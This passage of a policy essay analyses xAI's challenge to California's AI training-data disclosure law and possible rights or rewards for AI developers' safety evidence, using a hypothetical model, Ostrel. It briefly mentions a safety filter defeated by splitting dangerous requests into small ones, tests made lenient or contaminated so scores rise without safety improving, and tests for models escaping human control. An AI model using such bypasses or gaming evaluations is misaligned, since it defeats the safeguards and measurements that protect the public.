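In *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), xAI argued that competitors could use the details to find data they lacked and improve their own models. It relied on the Supreme Court's decision in Monsanto's pesticide case that trade secrets can be property, and argued that publication would destroy this property and that California offered no compensation.

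xAI made the argument in two ways. It first claimed that forced disclosure is always a taking, like building a road across someone's land, because a trade secret is worthless once its owner can no longer keep others from knowing it. Hattingh knows of no company that has won this argument for a trade secret.

xAI's second claim depends on how much money the company loses, what public purpose the disclosure serves and whether the company could reasonably have expected secrecy. xAI said it had begun developing its datasets in early 2023, about a year before a legislator introduced AB 2013. Hattingh replies that AI regulation was only beginning then, so no company could count on staying unregulated. He thinks xAI's argument is stronger for older models, because they are already public and the company can no longer avoid the duty by withholding them.

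A general summary also probably would not reveal anything valuable. A company with a secret method for filtering data can say that it filters its data without describing the method. Anthropic and OpenAI both published summaries without suing.

Judge Jesus Bernal refused xAI's request in March 2026. PPC Land (2026) reports that he accepted that a dataset could be a trade secret, but found xAI's claims too general because the company had described how AI developers compete without alleging that its own datasets were unique or unusually large, or that its cleaning methods were distinctive. xAI can still try to prove this later in the case.

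xAI also argued that the law was too vague and violated its freedom of speech by forcing it to publish information. The speech argument came closer to succeeding. Bernal saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win on it, but the company had to show that it was likely to.

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. The judges appeared sceptical of the company at a hearing on 18 November 2026, according to *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026). But one judge asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). The court had not published a decision by 28 November, and AB 2013 remains in force.

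### What the case could mean for safety tests

The case concerns training data, not safety tests, and no court hearing it has decided whether a state may force a developer to publish test results. The property argument would be weak against SB 53 and the New York law, because both exempt trade secrets. Hattingh adds that the public has a more obvious interest in preventing mass deaths than in learning where a company found its data.

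xAI's own motion helps to make that distinction. The company complained that AB 2013 does not make developers warn the public about dangers, and that consumers care more about how well a model performs. Safety test results would tell people about both. It would be hard for xAI to use the same complaint against a law that required developers to publish them.

The argument would be stronger if a state removed the exemption and demanded complete test methods. A developer could more easily show that its hacking tasks and the software to run them were trade secrets, because they are much more specific than a summary of data sources. It could also point out that it had paid for the tests while the law let it keep them private. In light of Monsanto's case, a state that wants full test methods would be wise to give notice before developers pay for the tests.

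The speech argument is more dangerous to the safety laws. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that a broad ruling for xAI could threaten the laws in California, New York and Illinois, because they all force companies to publish information. A senior lawyer at Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, which filed a brief against xAI, told Transformer that he expected the courts to favour California, but worried that repeated requests for injunctions could keep getting such laws suspended.

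The same appeals court ruled on California's climate disclosure laws on 9 November 2026. According to the National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws* (2026), two of the three judges allowed the state to require large companies to report emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy. But the court found that the state probably may not require companies to publish predictions about how climate change will affect their business.

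If judges applied this distinction to AI, California could probably require Ostrel's developer to publish its 48% hacking score, but perhaps not its estimate of how likely a catastrophic attack is. Losing that estimate would be serious, because a score alone is poor evidence of how much harm a model will do. The comparison is uncertain, however, because a developer's risk assessment concerns its own product, while the climate reports also required judgements about business strategy that the court considered potentially ideological.

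### No approval before release

None of the three state laws makes a developer prove that its model is safe before releasing it. California requires the transparency report by the day of release, but the state does not have to read it or accept its conclusions.

In June 2026, the federal government took a small step towards a review like the FDA's. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes an order by President Trump that set up a system for officials to examine frontier models before public release. But the system is voluntary, so it gives the government no power to refuse approval.

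In September the White House turned to what Trump called "self-policing". On the 29th he signed a one-page accord with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Each company agreed to four layers of control:

- It will monitor its models during training and use, especially for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and chemistry, and prevent them from breaking into computer systems.
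- An internal team will check that these controls work.
- An independent auditor or evaluator will check them too.
- An independent committee of the board will receive the reports and make sure that the company fixes any problems.

The accord is not a law. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not appoint a common auditor or specify how to test a model. The companies will meet to agree on standards. None of the four layers requires a company to publish its test results or the auditor's findings, so the accord could improve safety without giving outsiders more evidence.

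The accord could still lead to binding rules. Its text, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), says that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". On 4 October, Trump also announced a group of officials called the Super Intelligence Force. According to Crowell & Moring, the group will report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days, or by about the start of February 2027.

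Drug-style data exclusivity would currently have no effect on American AI developers, because no American regulator approves AI models. Any reward for safety evidence would have to reach developers another way.

### Why developers publish without a reward

Developers may publish because the law requires it, because customers, employees and politicians expect it, or because they lose little by revealing what they publish. These explanations are compatible, but they lead to different conclusions about whether developers need a reward for publishing.

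xAI published its Grok 4 Fast card more than three months before SB 53 took effect, which suggests that California's law was not the only reason. European duties had begun to apply the month before, though, so reputation may not have been the whole reason either. Training-data summaries are clearer evidence that law matters. xAI posted its summary two days before California's deadline, although it was already suing to avoid the duty.

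Those summaries also show how little a company can disclose under a general duty. Popular AI reports that OpenAI's summary groups its data into broad sources, such as public material, partnerships, users and synthetic (computer-generated) data. A competitor could have guessed most of this, which is probably why OpenAI did not resist. xAI's lawsuit is consistent with this explanation, since the company objects to disclosing details that it thinks competitors could use.

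Incident reports are harder to explain in this way, because it embarrasses a company to admit that its agents attacked another business. But Hugging Face had disclosed the attack before OpenAI published its report, so the report is weak evidence that a developer would volunteer a damaging result that nobody else knew about.

Suppose Ostrel's developer would spend $50,000 writing a summary of its hacking tests. Publishing the tasks and software as well would cost it $1.5 million, because competitors would catch up and it would have to write new tasks once other models had trained on the old ones. Under California's law, the developer publishes the summary and may keep the rest secret, although publishing everything would save four competitors $2 million each, or $8 million in total.

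A reward for the summary would be wasted, because the developer has to publish it anyway. A reward of more than $1.5 million for the full tests could be worthwhile, if publishing them did not create a security risk. The competitors could fund that reward themselves by paying $400,000 each and still be much better off.

A state could instead require developers to publish the full tests without payment. This would save competitors money, but developers might run fewer or less useful tests. California's law requires developers to describe how they assess risk but leaves them considerable freedom over how to do it, so a developer that knows it must give away a $3 million set of tests may choose a cheaper one.

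## How a right over AI safety evidence could work, and the case against it

Nobody appears to have published a proposal to give AI developers an exclusive right or a compensation right over their safety evidence. Designs for one can be adapted from the rules for drugs and pesticides, but they are not anyone's stated position.

Three existing proposals come close to such a right, but none gives a developer a claim against a rival that relies on its tests. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) suggests that developers share test results and incident reports with other developers, but only those that contribute information of their own, to prevent free-riding. *AI Security Tax Incentive*, by the American policy group ARI, would give developers a tax credit for safety research if they publish the findings. *Certified Safe* (2024), a plan for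 government approval of frontier models, suggests that a regulator could requisition automated tests from the developers it trusts more, and that industry fees could support this.

### What the right would need

Data exclusivity works for a drug like velotrine because four conditions hold:

- A regulator demands evidence before a company may sell, so a rival must either rely on the originator's tests or run its own.
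- The originator's results apply to the rival's product.
- The tests cost far more to run than to reuse.
- The product stays useful for longer than the right lasts, so others eventually benefit from free reliance.

A compensation right depends less on the last condition, because rivals can use the evidence immediately.

AI developers do not yet face a legal gate of this kind in the United States or the European Union. ARI (2026) reports that the Trump administration now regularly prevents releases of frontier models without specifying its criteria. A right over evidence could not apply to such decisions, because nobody knows what evidence would satisfy the officials. A more formal gate may follow. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) notes that Anthropic has proposed a testing regime like the one the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) uses to certify aircraft.

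### Could a regulator approve AI models?

Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, define approval regulation as a system in which a company must test its product and the regulator uses the results to decide whether the company may proceed. They argue that the powers to require tests and to refuse approval reinforce each other. The regulator usually sets a higher standard than the company would, so the company tests more. The company also has reason to behave well, because it will need approval for its next product.

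Carpenter and Ezell doubt that the system would suit frontier AI at present. A drug regulator knows which molecule it is approving, knows that many drugs can damage the liver, and can count how often this happens in thousands of patients. But a customer can change an AI model by training it further or connecting it to new tools. Catastrophic risk also has no established indicators, and tests tend to cover dangers people have already imagined. They give the example of stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

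*Certified Safe* is more hopeful, partly because few companies can afford to train a frontier model. Its plan follows the FAA's process for new aircraft. A company would need permission before training a model above a certain size. During training, the company and the regulator would agree on safety requirements and the tests to show that the model meets them. The company would then run the tests, and the regulator would repeat a sample of them, preferably without revealing in advance which ones.

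Even this plan describes two deep problems that need much more research: writing a complete list of requirements and proving that a model meets them. An exclusive right adopted now could therefore reward developers for evidence that regulators do not yet know how to interpret. Regulators may learn to interpret it over time. Carpenter and Ezell note that American drug regulation took most of a century to develop, starting with a 1906 law that let the government remove drugs from the market but not block them before sale.

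### What tests cost and how long models last

There seems to be no reliable public figure for the cost of a full safety evaluation of a frontier model. *Certified Safe* says that some tests, especially automated ones, are expensive to set up but cheap to repeat. It also reports that the most capable models cost more than $100 million to train in 2024, and cites a projection of $1 billion by 2027. A $20 million test programme would be 20% of the first figure and 2% of the second.

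Delay may hurt developers more than the expense of testing. *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (R&D World, 2026) cites a tracker showing that the median gap between a leading lab's frontier releases fell from about 170 days in 2023 to 49 in 2026. Under the European code, finding outside evaluators and giving them time to work could take eight weeks, a week longer than that gap.

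At this pace, a lab would release about 37 models during the five years of data exclusivity that a new drug receives in the United States. An old model can stay in use after a new release, but *Certified Safe* observes that new models overtake the leading ones every year. A five-year right would therefore outlast nearly all the models it covered, and rivals would gain free use of the evidence when hardly anyone still needed it.

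| Condition | Results on one model | Reusable test methods | Proven safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would a regulator demand it? | Yes, from every developer | Only if it requires or accepts that particular test | Yes, if the model is dangerous without them |
| Does it apply to a rival's model? | Rarely | Yes, but the rival must run the test itself | Partly, and the rival must test it again |
| Does it cost far more to produce than to reuse? | Yes, but rivals can reuse little of it | Often, especially if the test is automated | It depends on how much retesting is needed |
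| How long does it stay useful? | Perhaps a year | Perhaps a few years | Until someone finds a way around it |

Test results on a single model are poorly suited to a property right. If Ostrel, the hypothetical frontier model, solves 48% of a set of hacking tasks, rival developers still do not know how their own models would score. The FDA, by contrast, can combine the experience of thousands of patients because they all took the same drug. Carpenter and Ezell warn that regulators will find it harder to apply findings from one AI system to another as the systems become more varied.

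Test methods fit the conditions best. Ostrel's hacking tasks, and the software that runs them, would work on a rival's model too. The tasks also become less useful as models learn to solve them. *Certified Safe* reports that nearly all the standard benchmarks for frontier AI stop being informative within a few years, and model releases have become much more frequent since the paper appeared.

Safeguards fall in between. Suppose Ostrel's developer shows that a filter blocks almost all requests for help with weapons. A rival could save a lot of research by trying the same filter, but would have to test it again on its own model.

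### Three possible designs

Each design assumes that a regulator requires safety evidence before a developer may release a frontier model.

| | Short ban on reliance | Publication with payment | Benefit for publishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The regulator accepts a new test or proof of a safeguard, and the developer publishes it | A rival uses the published evidence in its own application | The developer publishes the evidence, including unfavourable results |
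| Term | Three months | Two years from publication | As long as the evidence stays public and up to date |
| Scope | Rivals may read the evidence and run the tests, but may not use them to win approval | Rivals may use the evidence at once if they offer to pay | Anyone may use the evidence for free |
| Enforcement | The regulator sets aside applications that break the ban | The regulator requires an offer, and an arbitrator settles the price | The tax authority or regulator can withdraw the benefit |

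The ban needs one exception that drug law does not emphasise. If a new test reveals that a rival's model is dangerous, the regulator must be able to act immediately. The developer's right should only stop rivals from using its tests to support their own applications.

Publishing the evidence and requiring rivals to pay for its use resembles American pesticide law without the ten years of exclusive use. As under that law, the regulator should not delay a rival's model while the companies argue about the price. A two-year right to payment would cover much of a test's useful life and leave some time for free use.

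Several organisations have proposed versions of a benefit for developers that publish safety evidence, which would give them no right against their rivals. ARI proposes a tax credit worth 25% of qualifying safety spending for developers that spend more than in the previous year, publish their findings and keep a public safety policy. A developer that spent $20 million, up from $16 million the year before, would receive $5 million if the credit applied to all of that spending, or $1 million if it applied only to the increase. Taxpayers would bear the cost, but the credit would not depend on whether the tests went well, which is a clear advantage over a right that pays only when someone wants to use the evidence.

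Others would offer legal protection. Ball (2025) proposes that private bodies certify developers that volunteer for oversight, and that certified developers no longer be liable when customers misuse their models. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) also considers immunity in exchange for outside audits and disclosure. In 2025, OpenAI instead suggested exempting developers from state rules if they joined a federal scheme on model security (Insurance Journal, 2025).

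Immunity is a badly targeted reward because it is worth most to the developer of the most dangerous model. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $2 billion of harm, and a court would make its developer pay for that harm. Immunity saves the developer an expected $20 million. A developer whose model has a 0.1% chance of causing the same harm saves only $2 million, even if it publishes better evidence. In both cases, anyone harmed would lose the compensation.

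Whatever the benefit, it should come after publication, not in return for a promise. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. The drugs' makers had committed to 85 further studies, and five years later they had fulfilled 26 of those commitments.

### A $20 million test programme with four followers

Suppose the law requires developers to show that their models will not escape human control. One developer spends $16 million creating a set of tests and $4 million running them on its model, Ostrel. The regulator accepts the tests. Four rivals each have a new model ready and could run the same tests on it for $4 million. Creating its own tests would cost a rival another $16 million and take four months.

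Each rival's new model would earn $6 million a month more than the model it replaces. Under a three-month ban on reliance, a rival that waits loses $18 million. A rival that creates its own tests spends $16 million and loses $24 million during the four months, for a total of $40 million. So all four wait, and together they lose $72 million. Suppose a third of this business goes to Ostrel's developer, while the other customers keep their older models.

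| $ million | Free reliance | Three-month ban | Payment of $4 million each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ostrel's developer spends on tests | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| It gains from its rivals | 0 | 24 | 16 |
| Its net cost | 20 | −4 | 4 |
| Cost to each rival, including lost profit | 4 | 22 | 8 |
| Combined net cost to the five companies | 36 | 84 | 36 |

The ban leaves Ostrel's developer $24 million better off than free reliance does, but costs its rivals $72 million. Customers also wait three months for four new models. If each rival instead pays the developer $4 million, the developer recovers the full cost of creating the tests and nobody is delayed.

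Under the ban, rivals could negotiate licences instead of waiting. A rival would pay up to $18 million to release its model at once, and Ostrel's developer would accept anything above the $6 million of business it would lose. At $12 million each, four licences would bring in $48 million, three times what the tests cost to create. The fee depends on how much the rival would lose by waiting, so if the rivals' models earned ten times as much, licences for the same tests would cost about ten times as much. Ostrel's developer might also refuse to license anyone, hoping that customers who switch to Ostrel will stay after the ban ends.

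With 49 days between releases, a rival might abandon the blocked model and prepare the next one, which would reduce both the rival's loss and the developer's reward. A longer ban would restore the reward, but if it lasted seven months or more, rivals would do better to create their own tests, and the industry would pay for the same work several times.

The payment has to cover more than an equal share of the costs. If the five companies split the $16 million equally, each would pay $3.2 million for the tests and $4 million to run them. Ostrel's developer would be no better off than the companies that waited, although it risked having the regulator reject its tests. Each company might then prefer someone else to go first, as Aster and Birch did.

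A payment of $4 million removes that problem only if the regulator is certain to accept the tests. With a one-in-four chance of rejection, each rival would have to pay about $5.3 million for Ostrel's developer to break even on average. A rival would still spend far more creating its own tests. The break-even price also depends on how many rivals rely on the tests. If only one did, $4 million would return only a quarter of the cost, so a fixed price set in advance could be much too high or too low.

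### Keeping safety knowledge from those who need it

When a patient cannot afford velotrine, the harm falls mainly on that patient. If a developer releases a dangerous model because it lacked a good test, the model could harm people who have never used it. Carpenter and Ezell describe the risks from such models as potentially contagious. Any restriction on the spread of safety evidence is therefore more harmful for AI than for drugs.

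Under a ban on reliance, a rival could still run the tests, but it would have less reason to while the results could not help it win approval. It might write a quicker, weaker test instead, and an inexperienced regulator might accept that test. Requiring payment instead of banning reliance would avoid most of this danger, because the rival could use the better test from the first day.

The exchange that Kolt and colleagues propose has a similar weakness. A developer that contributes nothing receives nothing, even though its models may most need better safeguards. Their proposal reduces this problem by also sending the information to governments and independent experts. Under any of the three designs, the law should let everyone use urgent warnings, such as news of an easy way to disable a common safeguard, without waiting or paying.

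The objection is very strong against a ban of several years, and still strong against one of three months. It is much weaker against a payment, unless the price is so high that some developers avoid the test.

### Small developers and open models

Approval tends to favour large, established companies even when nobody owns the evidence. *Certified Safe* notes that companies with more products are likely to win approval faster and with less evidence, and suggests subsidies for newcomers. A right over evidence would add another cost for those newcomers.

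The cost could be large compared with the rest of a newcomer's budget. In 2024, training a model large enough to need approval under the plan cost more than $150 million. *Certified Safe* cites a projection that better algorithms and cheaper computing will let a company build an equally capable model for $1 million by 2028. A $4 million payment for Ostrel's tests would then be four times the cost of training.

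The law could base payments on revenue. If the companies that used Ostrel's tests divided the $16 million this way, one with 2% of their combined revenue would pay $320,000. A university that gave away an open model and earned nothing from it would pay nothing. But a large company might also give away a model and earn money from related services, so the rule would have to count that revenue as well as direct sales. If small developers pay less, others must pay more for Ostrel's developer to recover its costs.

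Newcomers would be worse off under a compensation right than under free reliance, but better off than if the law required tests and gave them no access to anyone else's. Without that access, each newcomer in the example would have to spend $20 million, so paying $4 million instead would be a considerable saving. A ban would not give them this saving, although legislators could exempt small companies from the ban.

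Open models raise a further problem because thousands of people may download and modify a model, and many of their changes can affect its safety. Carpenter and Ezell point out that the companies and individuals making these changes may lack the money, skill and information to test the result. A payment rule would have to specify which of them must pay, and the regulator might never learn that most of them exist.

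### Paying for good news

Suppose Ostrel's developer discovers that its filter fails when users split a dangerous request into many small ones. Rivals could save money and prevent harm by abandoning similar filters. But no rival would cite this finding when seeking approval for its own model, so neither a ban on citing the developer's evidence nor a required payment for citing it would reward the discovery. The payment between Aster and Birch had the same weakness.

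A right over test methods works better than a right over results, because rivals may need a test whether or not Ostrel passed it. They would still prefer an easy one. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) warns that companies may make their tests too lenient so that their own models are less likely to fail. The regulator would have to decide which tests count, because if rivals could choose, a test that every model passed might bring in four payments and a demanding one none.

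Paying only for unfavourable evidence can also fail. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020) proposes that governments make AI companies buy oversight from private regulators, which would compete for their business under government supervision. *Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models such a market and finds that paying regulators only when they catch unsafe behaviour can weaken their incentive to invest in better tests. AI companies learn to adapt their conduct to how closely regulators watch them, so a regulator with better tests may catch little unsafe behaviour and so earn little.

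Reduced penalties could also reward companies for disclosing their own violations. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes arrangements in which a company faces a lower penalty, or none, if its own systematic audits reveal a violation and it promptly reports and corrects the problem. Serious or bad-faith violations can remain punishable. These arrangements give a company no reason to look for dangers that break no rule.

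### Publishing dangerous details

Attackers can learn from published safety tests. Questions that measure whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, for example, may also indicate which steps are hardest. Developers may also train their models on a published test, deliberately or by accident, which raises the scores without making the models any safer. Carpenter and Ezell list this contamination among the reasons AI tests can mislead.

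A regulator can avoid both problems by using the tests without publishing them. Ostrel's developer would hand over the tasks and software, the regulator would run them on the rivals' models, and the rivals would pay. Drug regulators already use an originator's confidential file this way, but rivals don't pay for it. *Certified Safe* recommends that the regulator build its own collection of private tests, and Kolt and colleagues propose sending some information about cyber and biological risks only to governments.

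Outside researchers cannot check whether secret tests are well designed, and a company whose model fails one may find it hard to challenge the result. The regulator would also need secure computers and expert staff. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the general method and the scores, give a few independent experts the full test, and keep the dangerous details private.

### Would developers do the work anyway?

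A right is wasteful if developers would produce the evidence without it. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* gives several reasons they might. Governments increasingly demand safety tests, and a company that develops its own can shape them to suit itself. Preparing a model to do its best in a test can also show the company how to make its models more capable. These reasons explain why companies develop tests, but not why they would publish rigorous ones in a form their rivals could use.

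Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, argues formally that a developer may invest too little in safety. In the paper's setup, one company supplies an AI model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it in their chatbots. An agency loses money if its chatbot makes a serious mistake, such as giving unqualified legal advice about a cancelled booking. The supplier decides how much safety training to do for all its customers, then negotiates a fee with each. Each customer can also add its own safety training.

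Suppose the supplier can run a $2.5 million programme that saves its customers $10 million in total, or a $10 million programme that saves them $20 million. The supplier and its customers together gain $7.5 million from the smaller programme and $10 million from the larger one. But if the supplier's fees equal only half the savings, it makes $2.5 million from the smaller programme and nothing from the larger one, so it chooses the smaller.

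In Tsoy's model, if customers pay a flat fee and still do some safety training themselves, the supplier's spending is roughly this fraction of the amount that would be best for the industry:

φ^(1/(1 − ρ)),

where φ is the supplier's bargaining power, from 0 to 1, and ρ measures how well its training carries over to the customers' own tasks. If both are 0.5, the fraction is a quarter, as in the example. If φ rises to 0.8, it is 64%. The shortfall is therefore larger when the supplier has little bargaining power.

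The customers would collectively be willing to pay for more safety than they get by negotiating separately. A subsidy to the supplier could help, and the government could recover part of the money by taxing the companies that benefit. A minimum safety standard could also raise spending, but if it were too strict the supplier might leave the market. By contrast, competition generally leads the customers themselves to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profit.

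Tsoy's model covers only smaller errors that more training can reduce, not catastrophic risk. It deals with safety itself rather than evidence of safety, and its main version has only one supplier, so no rival can copy the supplier's tests. The model supports the general claim that companies do too little when others receive much of the benefit, and it makes a better case for a subsidy than for an exclusive right. Companies could fall even further short on catastrophic risks, because most of the people at risk pay the developer nothing, but the model does not show this.

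*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models a technology race and finds that rewarding companies that follow safety measures can also speed up development in some scenarios. Faster development would be welcome for many technologies, but less so to people who think AI is already advancing too fast for regulators to keep up.

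The five companies could also avoid the need for a right by paying for the tests together. In the example, each would contribute $3.2 million at the start, and none would gain by waiting for another to go first. Felstead (2025) argues that joint safety testing could reduce catastrophic risks, but that companies may avoid it for fear of breaking American competition law. A narrow exemption from that law for shared tests looks easier to write than a new property right, though it would still have to bar the companies from using their meetings to agree on prices or release dates.

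Shared liability would give AI companies another reason to cooperate. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes a scheme in which each company pays part of the cost if another company's model causes a catastrophe. This might lead companies to develop and share safety technology. A careful company would have to help pay for a careless one's mistakes, so it would want some power to inspect its rivals.

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) suggests prizes of millions or billions of dollars for major breakthroughs in safety. A prize lets everyone use the result immediately and could reward a university or small company with no product to sell. Somebody would have to find the money. They would also have to define a breakthrough, which would be easier for a specific test than for safety in general.

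The private regulators that Clark and Hadfield propose could spread the cost of tests without developers paying each other. One regulator could create Ostrel's tests for $16 million and recover the money through fees from all five companies. But if the tests were public, a competing private regulator could copy them and charge lower fees, so regulators would free-ride instead of developers.
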